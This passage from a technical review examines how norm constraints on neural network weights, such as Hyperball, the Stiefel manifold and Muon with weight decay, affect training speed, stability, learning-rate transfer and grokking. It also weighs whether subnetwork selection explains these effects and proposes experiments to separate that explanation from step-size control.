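maximize ⟨G, Φ⟩ subject to ‖Φ‖₂ = 1 and ‖W − ηRΦ‖₂ = R

where G is the gradient, averaged over recent steps, and ⟨G, Φ⟩ is the rate at which the loss falls in that direction. The weights therefore move downhill as fast as they can without leaving the sphere.

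Thinking Machines Lab's blog post *Modular Manifolds* constrains weight matrices to a manifold, a curved surface that looks flat up close. It uses the Stiefel manifold, which is stricter than a simple example such as a sphere. For a matrix with at least as many rows as columns, it requires WᵀW = I, which makes every singular value exactly 1. The method picks the step A that reduces the loss fastest subject to ‖A‖₂ ≤ η and AᵀW + WᵀA = 0. The second condition keeps the step tangent to the manifold, and a small correction then brings W + A back onto it. The "modular" part combines limits on individual layers into a limit for the whole network, which determines how to divide the learning rate among the layers. The post tests only a small image classifier trained for three epochs. The classifier was more accurate than when trained with AdamW, but each step took longer.

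### Weight decay as an implicit bound

Ordinary weight decay also limits the norm, though less directly. Suppose each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay strength, and adds an update of size at most η. If the norm is w before the step, then afterward it is at most

(1 − ηλ)w + η

With learning rate η, weight decay λ and an update of norm at most η, weights of norm w have norm at most (1 − ηλ)w + η after one step. This bound equals w when w = 1/λ. If the norm is above 1/λ, decay removes more than the update can add, and if it is below, it can't rise past 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the limit is 10. A norm of 30 falls to at most 29.98 after one step, and the largest possible excess over 10 halves about every 700 steps.

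The argument works for any norm that limits the size of the updates. It suits Muon because Muon sets every singular value of its update to 1 before multiplying by the learning rate η, which makes the update's spectral norm exactly η. In the long run, weight decay with coefficient λ therefore keeps the spectral norm of the weights at or below 1/λ. AdamW doesn't control the spectral norm of its updates, so it doesn't guarantee this bound.

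Chen, Li and Liu (2026) proved a stronger result in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*. Muon with weight decay implicitly solves an optimization problem that limits the spectral norm of the weights. A simplified case without momentum shows why. When the gradient G isn't zero, the weights stop moving only when the update and the decay cancel, which happens at

W = −msign(G)/λ

where msign(G) is the gradient with its singular values set to 1. Of all matrices with a spectral norm of at most 1/λ, this one lies farthest downhill, so the weights have gone as far as the limit allows. If the loss has a minimum inside the limit, the weights can also settle there.

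In practice, norms usually stay far below the worst case, because successive updates point in different directions and partly cancel. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) gives the balance point for a K × C matrix as

‖W‖_F ≈ √(KC · η/λ)

With a learning rate of η = 0.002 and a decay strength of λ = 0.2, a typical weight has a size of about 0.1, while the worst-case limit is 5. If a typical update changes each weight by about η, its size relative to the weights is √(ηλ), or 2 percent. This ratio depends only on the product of the learning rate and the decay strength.

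Wen and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing those settings to η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, whose product is the same. The norms of two attention matrices roughly doubled, as the formula implies, and the two training loss curves nearly overlapped. In networks with normalization layers, the norm therefore seems to matter much less than the relative step size.

### A steady relative step size

If the weight norm grows fourfold and the updates stay the same size, the relative step size falls to a quarter. Under plain gradient descent, the drop is larger in a scale-invariant layer, where multiplying the weights by a positive number doesn't change the output, usually because a normalization layer undoes the change. Multiplying these weights by 4 divides the gradient by 4, since it takes four times as much movement to change their direction by the same amount. The update is a quarter as large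 and the weights are four times as large, so the relative step size falls to a sixteenth.

The norm in such a layer also tends to grow. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, because changing their length has no effect on the loss, so each step of plain gradient descent gives

‖new W‖² = ‖W‖² + η²‖G‖²

Without weight decay, learning therefore slows down even at a constant learning rate. According to *Muown Implicitly Performs Angular Step-size Decay* (2026), one effect of weight decay in these networks is to keep the change in direction from collapsing. A fixed norm does this from the first step, whereas decay takes time to reach its balance point.

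Fixing the norm also makes weight decay nearly redundant, as the norm clamp did in the grokking experiments. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) shows that weight decay's only remaining effect on direction is equivalent to raising the learning rate from η to η/(1 − ηλ), an increase of 0.04 percent when ηλ is 0.0004.

Wen and colleagues' main result is that Muon with Hyperball trained language models with 1.2 billion parameters 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW, meaning that AdamW would have needed that much more data to reach the same loss. They describe this as a gain over weight decay, but Muon with weight decay already gains about 10 percent over AdamW on the same measure, so the gain from replacing weight decay with the constraint is roughly 9 to 18 percent. On a public benchmark with a smaller model, AdamW needed 4,875 steps with Hyperball to reach a loss of about 3.28,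 compared with 5,625 without it. Muon took 3,325 steps either way, though its final loss was very slightly lower with Hyperball.

In *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the step-size explanation. They trained a language model using Muon with Hyperball and recorded how far each step turned the weights, relative to the size of the update. They then trained with ordinary Muon and weight decay, adjusting the learning rate at every step to reproduce those values, and also did the reverse. Both times, most of the difference between the loss curves disappeared. A different learning rate schedule can therefore reproduce most of Hyperball's effect without constraining the norm.

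The same experiments help explain why Hyperball starts slowly and catches up later. With ordinary Muon, the norm grows early in training and the relative step size falls quickly, while Hyperball keeps the relative step size high. Wen and colleagues compare the loss landscape to a river valley with steep sides. Large steps bounce between the sides, which raises the loss, but they also move the network farther down the valley. The bouncing fades when the learning rate falls at the end of training. Xiao and colleagues tried lowering the learning rate sooner, which made Hyperball faster early on but could worsen its final loss. They tested only Muon on standard language models, so the match might be less close with other optimizers.

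If the relative step size is what matters, one learning rate should suit networks of many sizes. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the best learning rate varied by a factor of 1.4 across depths from 4 to 512 layers, compared with about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon. It varied by the same factor of 1.4 across widths from 128 to 2,048. They tried learning rates spaced a factor of 1.4 apart, so the best one shifted by at most one setting.

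*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) disputes the result for depth. In its experiments, Hyperball's best learning rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24, as width grew in proportion to depth. The proposed reason is that every layer's update changes the output, so the total change from one step grows with depth even when each layer's relative step size is fixed. If each layer's contribution is scaled down by the square root of the number of layers, the learning rate has to fall by the same factor. With that correction, the best rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016.

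Hyperball's efficiency at scale can depend heavily on correction rules for depth and the amount of training data. In the paper's largest runs, ordinary Muon would have needed 1.58 times as much computation to match Hyperball with these rules, but only 0.70 times as much to match it without them, so the constrained network was less efficient when uncorrected. A fixed norm makes the learning rate easier to interpret within a layer, but it doesn't guarantee that the same rate suits a deeper network.

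The relative step size also determines whether an update survives rounding. In *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) stored the weights in a 16-bit format, which loses any change smaller than a threshold between 1/510 and 1/256 of the weight. Under Muon, the norm of one attention matrix grew to about 129 while its updates had a norm of about 0.32, a ratio of about 1/400. Rounding erased many of the updates, along with the weight decay that should have kept the norm down. In a model with 240 million parameters, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit storage raised Muon's final loss by 1.15, but by only 0.02 when the Frobenius norm was fixed. Storing the main copy of the weights in 32 bits, a standard precaution, would avoid most of this problem without a constraint.

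### Limited sensitivity

A network f has a Lipschitz bound of K if, for any two inputs,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖

For a single matrix, the smallest such K is the spectral norm. In a chain of layers the bounds multiply, so ten matrices with a spectral norm of 2 give a bound of 1,024, while ten with a norm of 1 give a bound of 1. (ReLU doesn't raise the bound.) A similar inequality covers changes to the weights:

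‖(W + ΔW)x − Wx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ · ‖x‖

If a layer's input has length 1, a weight update with a spectral norm of 0.01 can change the layer's output by at most 0.01. Later layers can magnify the change, so limiting their sensitivity to inputs also limits the effect of updates to earlier layers. In principle, this prevents a small training step from causing a sudden jump in the loss.

Newhouse and colleagues tested the idea on transformers with 145 million parameters. They removed three common safeguards: layer normalization, QK normalization (which standardizes the vectors that attention compares), and a cap on the output scores. A transformer normally adds each block's output to its input, which can double the sensitivity at every block. The researchers instead took a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 1/N on the output in a model with N layers.

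| Network | Limit on spectral norm | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with safeguards | None | 0.7 billion | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Modified, without safeguards | None | 0.7 billion | None | Diverged | – |
| Modified, without safeguards | 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Modified, without safeguards | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
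| Modified, without safeguards | 16 | 2.8 billion | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

Accuracy here is how often the network correctly predicts the next token of internet text. The limits apply to a version of the spectral norm that accounts for each matrix's shape.

The modified network diverged without a constraint but trained with one, which is evidence of stability in the most familiar sense. However, a meaningful bound on sensitivity cut accuracy almost in half, and matching the standard network took four times as much data.

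A bound of 10^264 also rules out very little, because it would allow an invisible change in the input to produce an enormous change in the output. The guarantee therefore can't explain why the most accurate constrained network trained stably. The network's real sensitivity may be far below the bound, as its small activations suggest. Those activations aren't due only to the constraint, because an unconstrained baseline with a different architecture reached 37.4 percent accuracy with a largest activation of 1,464.

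Tight bounds seem more useful in small networks. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were both about 45 percent accurate but had bounds of 15 and 7,619. Fooling the one with the lower bound required larger deliberate distortions of the images. However, this is robustness after training, which is different from stability during training.

### Bounded activations and logits

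Training can also fail when activations or logits grow without limit. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, both in its final answer and inside attention. Attention logits are especially prone to this growth because each one is a product of the outputs of two weight matrices, so doubling both matrices quadruples the logits.

A norm constraint limits this growth if the layer's inputs are also bounded. Let the RMS size of a list of numbers be the square root of their average square. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* gives the bound

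RMS size of Wx ≤ ‖W‖_F · √(d_in/d_out) · RMS size of x

for a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs. Hyperball's usual starting weights have a Frobenius norm of √d_out, so a layer with 1,024 inputs could enlarge an activation by a factor of up to 32. Replacing the Frobenius norm with the spectral norm gives a tighter bound. If the spectral norm is √(d_out/d_in), the layer can't increase the RMS size at all.

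In Xie and colleagues' experiments on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, activations stayed nearly constant in size under the Spectral Sphere Optimizer but grew to about 100 times that size under AdamW. Under Muon, which has no explicit norm constraint, activations drifted only slightly and were also about 100 times smaller than under AdamW. Most of the difference therefore came from the choice of optimizer rather than the explicit constraint. Bounded norms may still play a role, because Muon's weight decay implicitly limits the spectral norm.

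Xie and colleagues also stress-tested their model by increasing its depth from 28 layers to 200. Under AdamW, the loss spiked often. The Spectral Sphere Optimizer gave the smoothest loss curve and the lowest loss of the optimizers they compared, which again included Muon.

An and colleagues separated the effect of the constraint from that of the optimizer more clearly by comparing Muon with constrained versions of a similar method. They removed the standard trainable normalization layers from a 330-million-parameter model but kept a few simpler ones.

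| Learning rate | Muon | Fixed Frobenius norm | Fixed spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 2.912 | 2.901 | 2.820 |
| 0.01 | 2.813 | 2.758 | 2.739 |
| 0.03 | Diverged | 2.781 | 2.819 |

The table shows the final validation loss. The constraints widened the range of usable learning rates and lowered the loss at the rates that worked for Muon.

With the usual normalization layers restored, raising the fixed Frobenius norm fivefold in a model with 600 million parameters changed perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 15.30 to 15.33. Trainable factors in the normalization layers shrank as the fixed norm grew, which offset much of the increase. Normalization and norm constraints therefore have much the same effect, and a constraint should help most in a network that has little normalization.

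Constraints don't make the other safeguards unnecessary, however. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* tracked six warning signs in constrained networks, including the size of attention scores and the share of unusually large activations. None grew as the networks went from 8 layers to 20, but the networks also used QK normalization and a gate on the output of attention. According to the paper, gating removed spikes in activation size and controlled exploding scores, so a fixed weight norm had evidently not prevented these problems by itself.

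### Speed, cost and repeatability

Constraints can add enough computation to cancel their benefits. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the Spectral Sphere Optimizer reached AdamW's final loss in 19 percent fewer steps, and Muon reached it in 12 percent fewer. But the Spectral Sphere Optimizer's search for the best update direction made each of its steps 11 percent slower than Muon's. Multiplying steps by time per step gives a saving over AdamW's training time of about 8 percent for the Spectral Sphere Optimizer and about 10 percent for Muon. The experiment used the best learning rate for AdamW, so tuning it for the other two optimizers might increase both savings.

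A variant that uses less compute takes an ordinary Muon step and then rescales the weights to the sphere. It was only 1 percent slower per step than Muon. It averaged 56.2 percent on a set of language tests, compared with 56.4 for the full method and 55.3 for Muon, so most of the improvement on these tests didn't require the search.

Stricter constraints also restrict what a layer can compute. Xie and colleagues argue that making every singular value equal, as the Stiefel manifold does, is too rigid, because a layer may need to pass on some features more strongly than others. Their method fixes only the largest singular value. Hyperball fixes the size of the weights, but a trainable factor in a neighboring normalization layer can make up for this, so it restricts a network less than it appears to.

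An and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion parameters and found consistent but small gains from the constraints. Perplexity was 12.99 with Muon and 12.85 to 12.92 with four constrained methods. Constrained training was no more repeatable, since results across five random seeds varied by about 0.004 with Muon and by 0.005 to 0.009 with the constraints. None of these experiments measured the last sense of stability, whether two copies of a network reach the same solution when they see the training data in different orders.

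## Whether subnetwork selection explains the effects of norm constraints

Steady step sizes, limited sensitivity and bounded activations already explain most of how norm constraints help training. Subnetwork selection might add to this explanation, because a constraint limits the total weight norm available to the parts of a network. Nobody seems to have published this argument, so the version below is a reconstruction.

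### The argument from a fixed total

Suppose a memorizing subnetwork has a squared norm of 90 and a generalizing one has 10. Without a constraint, the memorizing subnetwork can keep growing, because a network that already fits its training data can still lower its cross-entropy loss by making its output scores larger. Even if the memorizing subnetwork stays at 90, the generalizing one has to reach 810 to hold 90 percent of the total. If a constraint fixes the total at 100, the generalizing subnetwork needs to reach only 90, which forces the memorizing one down to 10.

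A norm constraint would therefore prevent a memorizing subnetwork from staying dominant by growing its weights. It would also leave the other subnetworks too small to disrupt training once one dominates. The loss should then spike less often, and training runs with different data orders should reach the same solution more often, because few alternatives remain.

The weakness of this argument is that the generalizing subnetwork outweighs the memorizing one by nine to one in both cases, whether the numbers are 810 and 90 or 90 and 10. Scaling all the weights by the same positive factor doesn't change the predictions of a ReLU network without biases, so the leftover 90 units harm them no more than the leftover 10 do.

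Subnetworks compete for norm share with or without a constraint, because rescaling all the weights cancels out of the norm-share equation. A constraint can therefore change the outcome only by changing the subnetworks' growth rates, through either the relative step size or the size of the output scores.

The selection argument is more likely to work through the scores than through the step size, because the step size speeds up or slows down all the subnetworks together. In the earlier two-circuit calculation, a lower norm gave the generalizing circuit a larger advantage over the memorizing one. But by the same reasoning, a constraint that holds the norm high should shrink that advantage.

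Truong and colleagues came closest to a direct test by tracking how the norm was divided among the embedding, hidden and output layers of a network learning modular addition. With the total norm clamped, each layer's fraction shifted by at most about 0.06 during training, and the largest shift was about the same without the clamp. Fixing the total evidently didn't increase competition among the layers. However, the memorizing and generalizing circuits both use all three layers, so one could replace the other without changing these fractions much.

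Many practical constraints fix the norm of each matrix separately, which is stricter than fixing the total norm. A subnetwork can then grow within a matrix only if other weights in that matrix shrink. This could limit a circuit that needs most of its norm in one layer. When Truong and colleagues shrank a single layer once by 20 percent and then let training continue, the generalization time changed by only about 3 percent. They didn't test a sustained constraint on each layer.

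### Constraints on layers and on neurons

A constraint on a whole layer may do little to change which neurons are selected. The evidence is indirect, because Sager and colleagues rescaled gradients instead of weights. Equalizing the gradients neuron by neuron kept the effective number of neurons at 99 percent of the layer, compared with about 60 percent in ordinary training. When each group of neurons shared one scaling factor, the effective number was 75 percent for pairs, 70 percent for groups of four, and near 60 percent for groups of eight or more. A shared factor preserves the differences between neurons in the same group, and most norm constraints apply one factor to an entire matrix.

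Rules applied to each neuron separately can keep far more neurons in use. The Nero optimizer, which normalizes each neuron's gradient and constrains its weights, kept the effective number of neurons at 98.6 percent of the layer, with a test accuracy of 98.5 percent. Gradient normalization seems to matter more than the weight constraint. When Sager and colleagues constrained the norm of each neuron's incoming weights without normalizing the gradients, the effective number reached only 66 percent of the layer.

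In these networks, weight decay causes much of the selection. Uniform decay wouldn't change the norm shares, but Sager and colleagues used an older form that adds the decay to the gradient before the Adam optimizer rescales both. Adam enlarges small gradients, and the decay along with them, so neurons with small gradients lose a larger fraction of their weight at each step. Adjusting only each neuron's decay kept 99 percent of the layer in use. A norm constraint that replaced this form of decay would remove a cause of selection instead of adding one.

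This matters because engineers use norm constraints mostly in language models. Sager and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters and counted the neurons with very small outgoing weights. With the older form of weight decay, 24 percent of neurons were nearly unused, compared with 0.9 percent with AdamW, which applies decay separately from the gradient. If hardly any neurons go unused under AdamW, a constraint has few losing neurons to suppress. Subnetworks made of individual weights could still compete, but nobody has shown that they cause the instability that constraints reduce.

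A dominant group of neurons also doesn't make a network more robust. When Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random, accuracy held up better in networks that used nearly all their neurons than in those dominated by a smaller group. Dominance was also easy to reverse, even though the dominant neurons held most of the norm. When they began equalizing the gradients of a network that had already grokked, the effective number of neurons rose from 60 to more than 95 percent of the layer within 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98 percent throughout.

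### A transformer confined to a sphere

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* reports the largest effect of a constraint on grokking, and it changes the network instead of the optimizer. The modified transformer rescales the vector passed between layers to length 1 before and after each layer. It also normalizes the last weight matrix and keeps every output score between −10 and 10. The other weights can still grow, so the constraints apply mainly to activations and scores.

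The table shows when the networks generalized on addition modulo 113, with ten random seeds per row.

| Learning rate | Network | Mean epoch | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | LayerNorm, with weight decay | 54,160 | 13,490 | 25% |
| 0.0001 | Sphere, with weight decay | 2,400 | 353 | 15% |
| 0.0001 | Sphere, no weight decay | 2,480 | 464 | 19% |
| 0.0006 | LayerNorm, with weight decay | 7,800 | 1,095 | 14% |
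| 0.0006 | Sphere, with weight decay | 1,560 | 853 | 55% |
| 0.0006 | Sphere, no weight decay | 820 | 199 | 24% |

Every run generalized. In the sphere networks, training and test accuracy rose together, so there was no separate memorization phase. At the lower learning rate, these networks generalized about 22 times faster than the LayerNorm baseline. Some of that gap reflects a slow baseline, which generalized seven times faster when the learning rate was raised sixfold. At the higher rate, the best sphere network was 9.5 times faster than the baseline.

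The timing varied less in absolute terms with the sphere, but mostly because the runs were shorter. Relative to the mean, the spread was somewhat smaller than the baseline's at the lower learning rate and larger at the higher one. The timing varied most when the sphere was combined with weight decay. The paper attributes this to step size, because decay shrinks weights whose scale no longer affects the output, and the same update then changes their direction more. The paper includes no baseline without weight decay, so it is unclear how much of the sphere's effect decay would otherwise provide.

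Bounded scores probably explain part of the speedup. If the right answer scores 10 and the 112 wrong ones score about 0, the right answer gets a probability of 99.5 percent. The probability can't go much higher than that, so the training loss never quite disappears. In Truong's temperature experiments, moderate scores also shortened the delay.

But the sphere may have a further effect. On modular multiplication, the baselines also had a normalized last matrix with fixed scaling, yet they needed about 28,000 to 31,000 epochs to reach 95 percent test accuracy, compared with about 2,200 for the sphere networks. This comparison isn't a perfect control, because trainable factors in the baselines' normalization layers can still enlarge the scores.

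Keeping only the five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99 percent test accuracy in both the trained baseline and sphere networks, so both reached the same kind of solution. Because the paper didn't track masks, norm shares or the growth of frequencies during training, we can't tell whether the sphere sped up competition or made it unnecessary.

The same constraint prevented generalization on the harder task from Jeong and colleagues' experiments, which involved combining rearrangements of five objects. The LayerNorm baseline generalized in eight of ten runs, after about 40,000 epochs on average. All 20 sphere runs fit the training data perfectly, but none generalized within 100,000 epochs, with or without weight decay.

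This result is the opposite of what the selection argument predicts, because memorization survived even though the network couldn't inflate its activations or scores. Apparently a constraint can preserve a bad subnetwork that dominates early in training, as well as remove one. The result doesn't refute the argument for cases where all the weights are constrained, because here the inner matrices could still grow.

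The delay can also disappear without any new norm constraint. In another of the paper's experiments on modular addition, a LayerNorm transformer forced to pay equal attention to every position generalized without a plateau on all ten seeds. Equal attention makes it harder for the network to treat (a, b) and (b, a) as unrelated pairs. This removes one way of memorizing and gives the network part of the rule.

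### Muon and equalized gradients

In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025) compared Muon with AdamW on several modular arithmetic tasks, greatest common divisors and the parity of 10-bit numbers. Across all tasks, networks reached 95 percent validation accuracy after an average of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW. Tveit et al. suggest several causes for the difference, including spectral norm constraints, but they didn't test these causes separately or measure subnetworks.

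*The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) separated two parts of Muon on addition modulo 97. One is orthogonalization, which sets every singular value of the update to about 1. The other multiplies the update by a number that depends on the matrix's shape. The table gives the step at which test accuracy first reached 95 percent and the step after which it stayed there, each averaged over five seeds.

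| Optimizer | First reaches 95% | Stays above 95% | Largest singular value | Frequencies in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 | 5.5 | Nearly even |
| Orthogonalization only | 1,744 | 1,744 | 6.2 | Nearly even |
| Shape scaling only | 3,088 | 4,932 | 11.0 | Concentrated |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 | 15.9 | Concentrated |

Orthogonalization accounts for the speedup on this task, and it controls the update rather than the weights. Muon can still end up with smaller weights than AdamW at the same learning rate, because its updates are smaller. For a 128 × 128 matrix and a learning rate of 0.001, an AdamW update that changes every weight by about 0.001 has a Frobenius norm of about 0.128, while a Muon update has a norm of about 0.011. The experiment didn't match step sizes or weight norms, so smaller weights could be part of the reason Muon was faster.

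The frequencies are more informative about selection. The networks that generalized faster had embeddings spread more evenly across frequencies, whereas they should have had more concentrated embeddings if networks generalize by picking out a few frequencies there. Wang calls this measure of concentration coarse, and it could miss selection inside individual neurons, which is where selection happened in He and colleagues' network.

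It is also unclear how much the embedding learned under Muon. Wang checked that it had changed from its starting values and found a change equal to 99.4 percent of its original norm. But an embedding that had only shrunk to 0.6 percent of its original size would give the same figure and would keep its random, fairly even mix of frequencies.

Some networks reached a good solution quickly but later lost it. Muon normally approximates orthogonalization with five rounds of calculation. When Wang used one round and dropped the shape scaling, networks reached 95 percent accuracy 20 percent sooner than with full Muon. But in six of eight runs accuracy later collapsed, to as low as 23 percent. These collapses would be surprising if generalization meant that one subnetwork had permanently replaced the others.

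A cap on the weights can also reduce the effect of each update, because when a step pushes a matrix past the cap, the correction that brings it back cancels some of the movement. In a preliminary experiment on addition modulo 31 with capped spectral norms, choosing steps that followed the boundary made the actual change in the weights about twice as large, and the network grokked sooner. Both versions had the same cap, so the result supports larger effective steps as the cause of the earlier grokking. It doesn't show that the cap itself helped, and the experiment didn't measure subnetworks.

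*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) sets all the singular values of the gradient to 1, as Muon does with its momentum, so that a matrix learns at the same speed in every direction. Networks with one hidden layer trained this way generalized after a few epochs on modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity. Ordinary gradient descent went through a long plateau on each task.

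Their explanation doesn't require competition. They analyze a toy problem with two weights. One quickly learns to separate the training examples. The other starts at a wrong value that spoils the test predictions, but it affects the training loss so little that it changes very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01 in the corresponding input, ordinary gradient descent takes about 690 steps to halve the wrong weight. If both weights learned at the same speed, it would take about 7. Meanwhile, the correct weight's share of the norm grows, even though neither weight affects the other. A rising norm share followed by generalization therefore doesn't establish competition.

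Selection might still matter in Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's full networks. If memorization uses the fast directions and the general rule uses the slow ones, equal speeds would remove memorization's head start. But they didn't measure either circuit, and their method also makes the steps much larger. In the hidden layer on addition modulo 97, the gradient's largest singular value was around 0.01 at the start of ordinary training. Raising it to 1 moves the weights about 100 times as far at the same learning rate, even along the fastest direction. They list only one learning rate per task.

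### Stability to data order

The clearest established link between subnetworks and stability comes from work on pruning, not norm constraints. Frankle and colleagues found that the heavily pruned subnetworks they studied matched the full network's accuracy only when training was stable to data order, meaning that error did not rise along a straight line between the solutions from different orderings (linear mode connectivity).

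Stable training may be the cause of a good subnetwork rather than its result. A mask comes from one finished run, and retraining the subnetwork is a second run with a different data order. If training is stable, the second run moves toward the same region as the first, where the mask keeps the right weights. If it is unstable, the second run may move toward a different solution, for which the mask is wrong.

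Frankle and colleagues' results with VGG-16, an image network, support this explanation. They pruned the network to 1.5 percent of its weights and reset those weights to their initial values. With the standard learning rate, the subnetwork reached 90.9 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the full network. The same subnetwork with new random weights reached 91.0 percent, so the original weights did not help. They then repeated the procedure, but raised the learning rate gradually over the first 30,000 of 63,000 steps. The subnetwork with its original weights reached 93.2 percent, close to the full network's 93.4 percent, while the subnetwork with new random weights reached only 90.7 percent.

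Changing only the early step sizes turned a failed ticket into a winning one. A norm constraint that prevents oversized steps might do the same. Good subnetworks would then be a by-product of step-size control, but someone who pruned the network afterward would find them and might mistakenly credit them with the stability.

Masks can affect stability too. *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) reports that winning tickets trained on different data orders reach solutions that connect well, unlike other sparse subnetworks. The paper also adapted tickets from smaller networks to a ResNet-32. With tickets from a ResNet-20, accuracy between two solutions fell by up to 8.7 percentage points. With tickets from the shallower ResNet-14, it fell by up to 69.7 points, and the trained networks were also less accurate. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) relates the connectivity of the full,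 unpruned network early in training to how well pruning works from that point.

Causation therefore probably runs in both directions, at least for image classifiers. These experiments did not vary norm constraints, and they are hard to compare with most of the grokking experiments, which use all the training data at every step and so have no data order to vary.

### Separating selection from step-size control

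Modular addition is a good task for testing the two explanations against each other, because researchers know which frequencies could compete. The main comparison would need two networks with the same starting weights and the same data:

1. Train one with a norm constraint, recording the relative step size of each matrix and the average size of the output scores.
2. Train the other without a constraint. Adjust its learning rates at every step to reproduce the recorded step sizes, as Xiao and colleagues did for language models, and use a temperature to match the scores.
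3. At regular intervals in both runs, record the mask from magnitude pruning, the norm share of each frequency, and the loss of accuracy when each frequency is removed.

If the two networks train equally smoothly and generalize equally early, the constraint works through step size and scores. If the constrained network still does better, subnetwork selection may be the reason, but only if the networks' masks or norm shares begin to differ before their loss or test accuracy does. Differences that appear later would result from better training.

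Matching alone can't rule out selection, because larger relative steps might help by speeding up selection. Testing this requires controlling the norm shares directly, for example by rescaling each frequency after every step to keep its share constant while leaving its phases free to change. If a constraint still steadies training with the shares fixed, a shift in norm share can't be the reason. The rescaling would also change the size of the steps, so the unconstrained comparison would need it too.

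Another useful test would be to train the winning subnetwork alone, with and without the constraint. If the constraint helps by selecting the subnetwork, its benefit should be much smaller than in the full network. The benefit should be similar if the constraint works by controlling step size, provided the relative step sizes and scores behave as they do in the full network. Repeating the test with a random mask that keeps the same number of weights in each layer would show whether any reduction in the benefit comes from having fewer weights.

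With random batches, the same matched runs could also include Frankle and colleagues' test of stability to data order. If the constrained and unconstrained networks become stable at the same point, step size and scores are enough to explain that kind of stability too.
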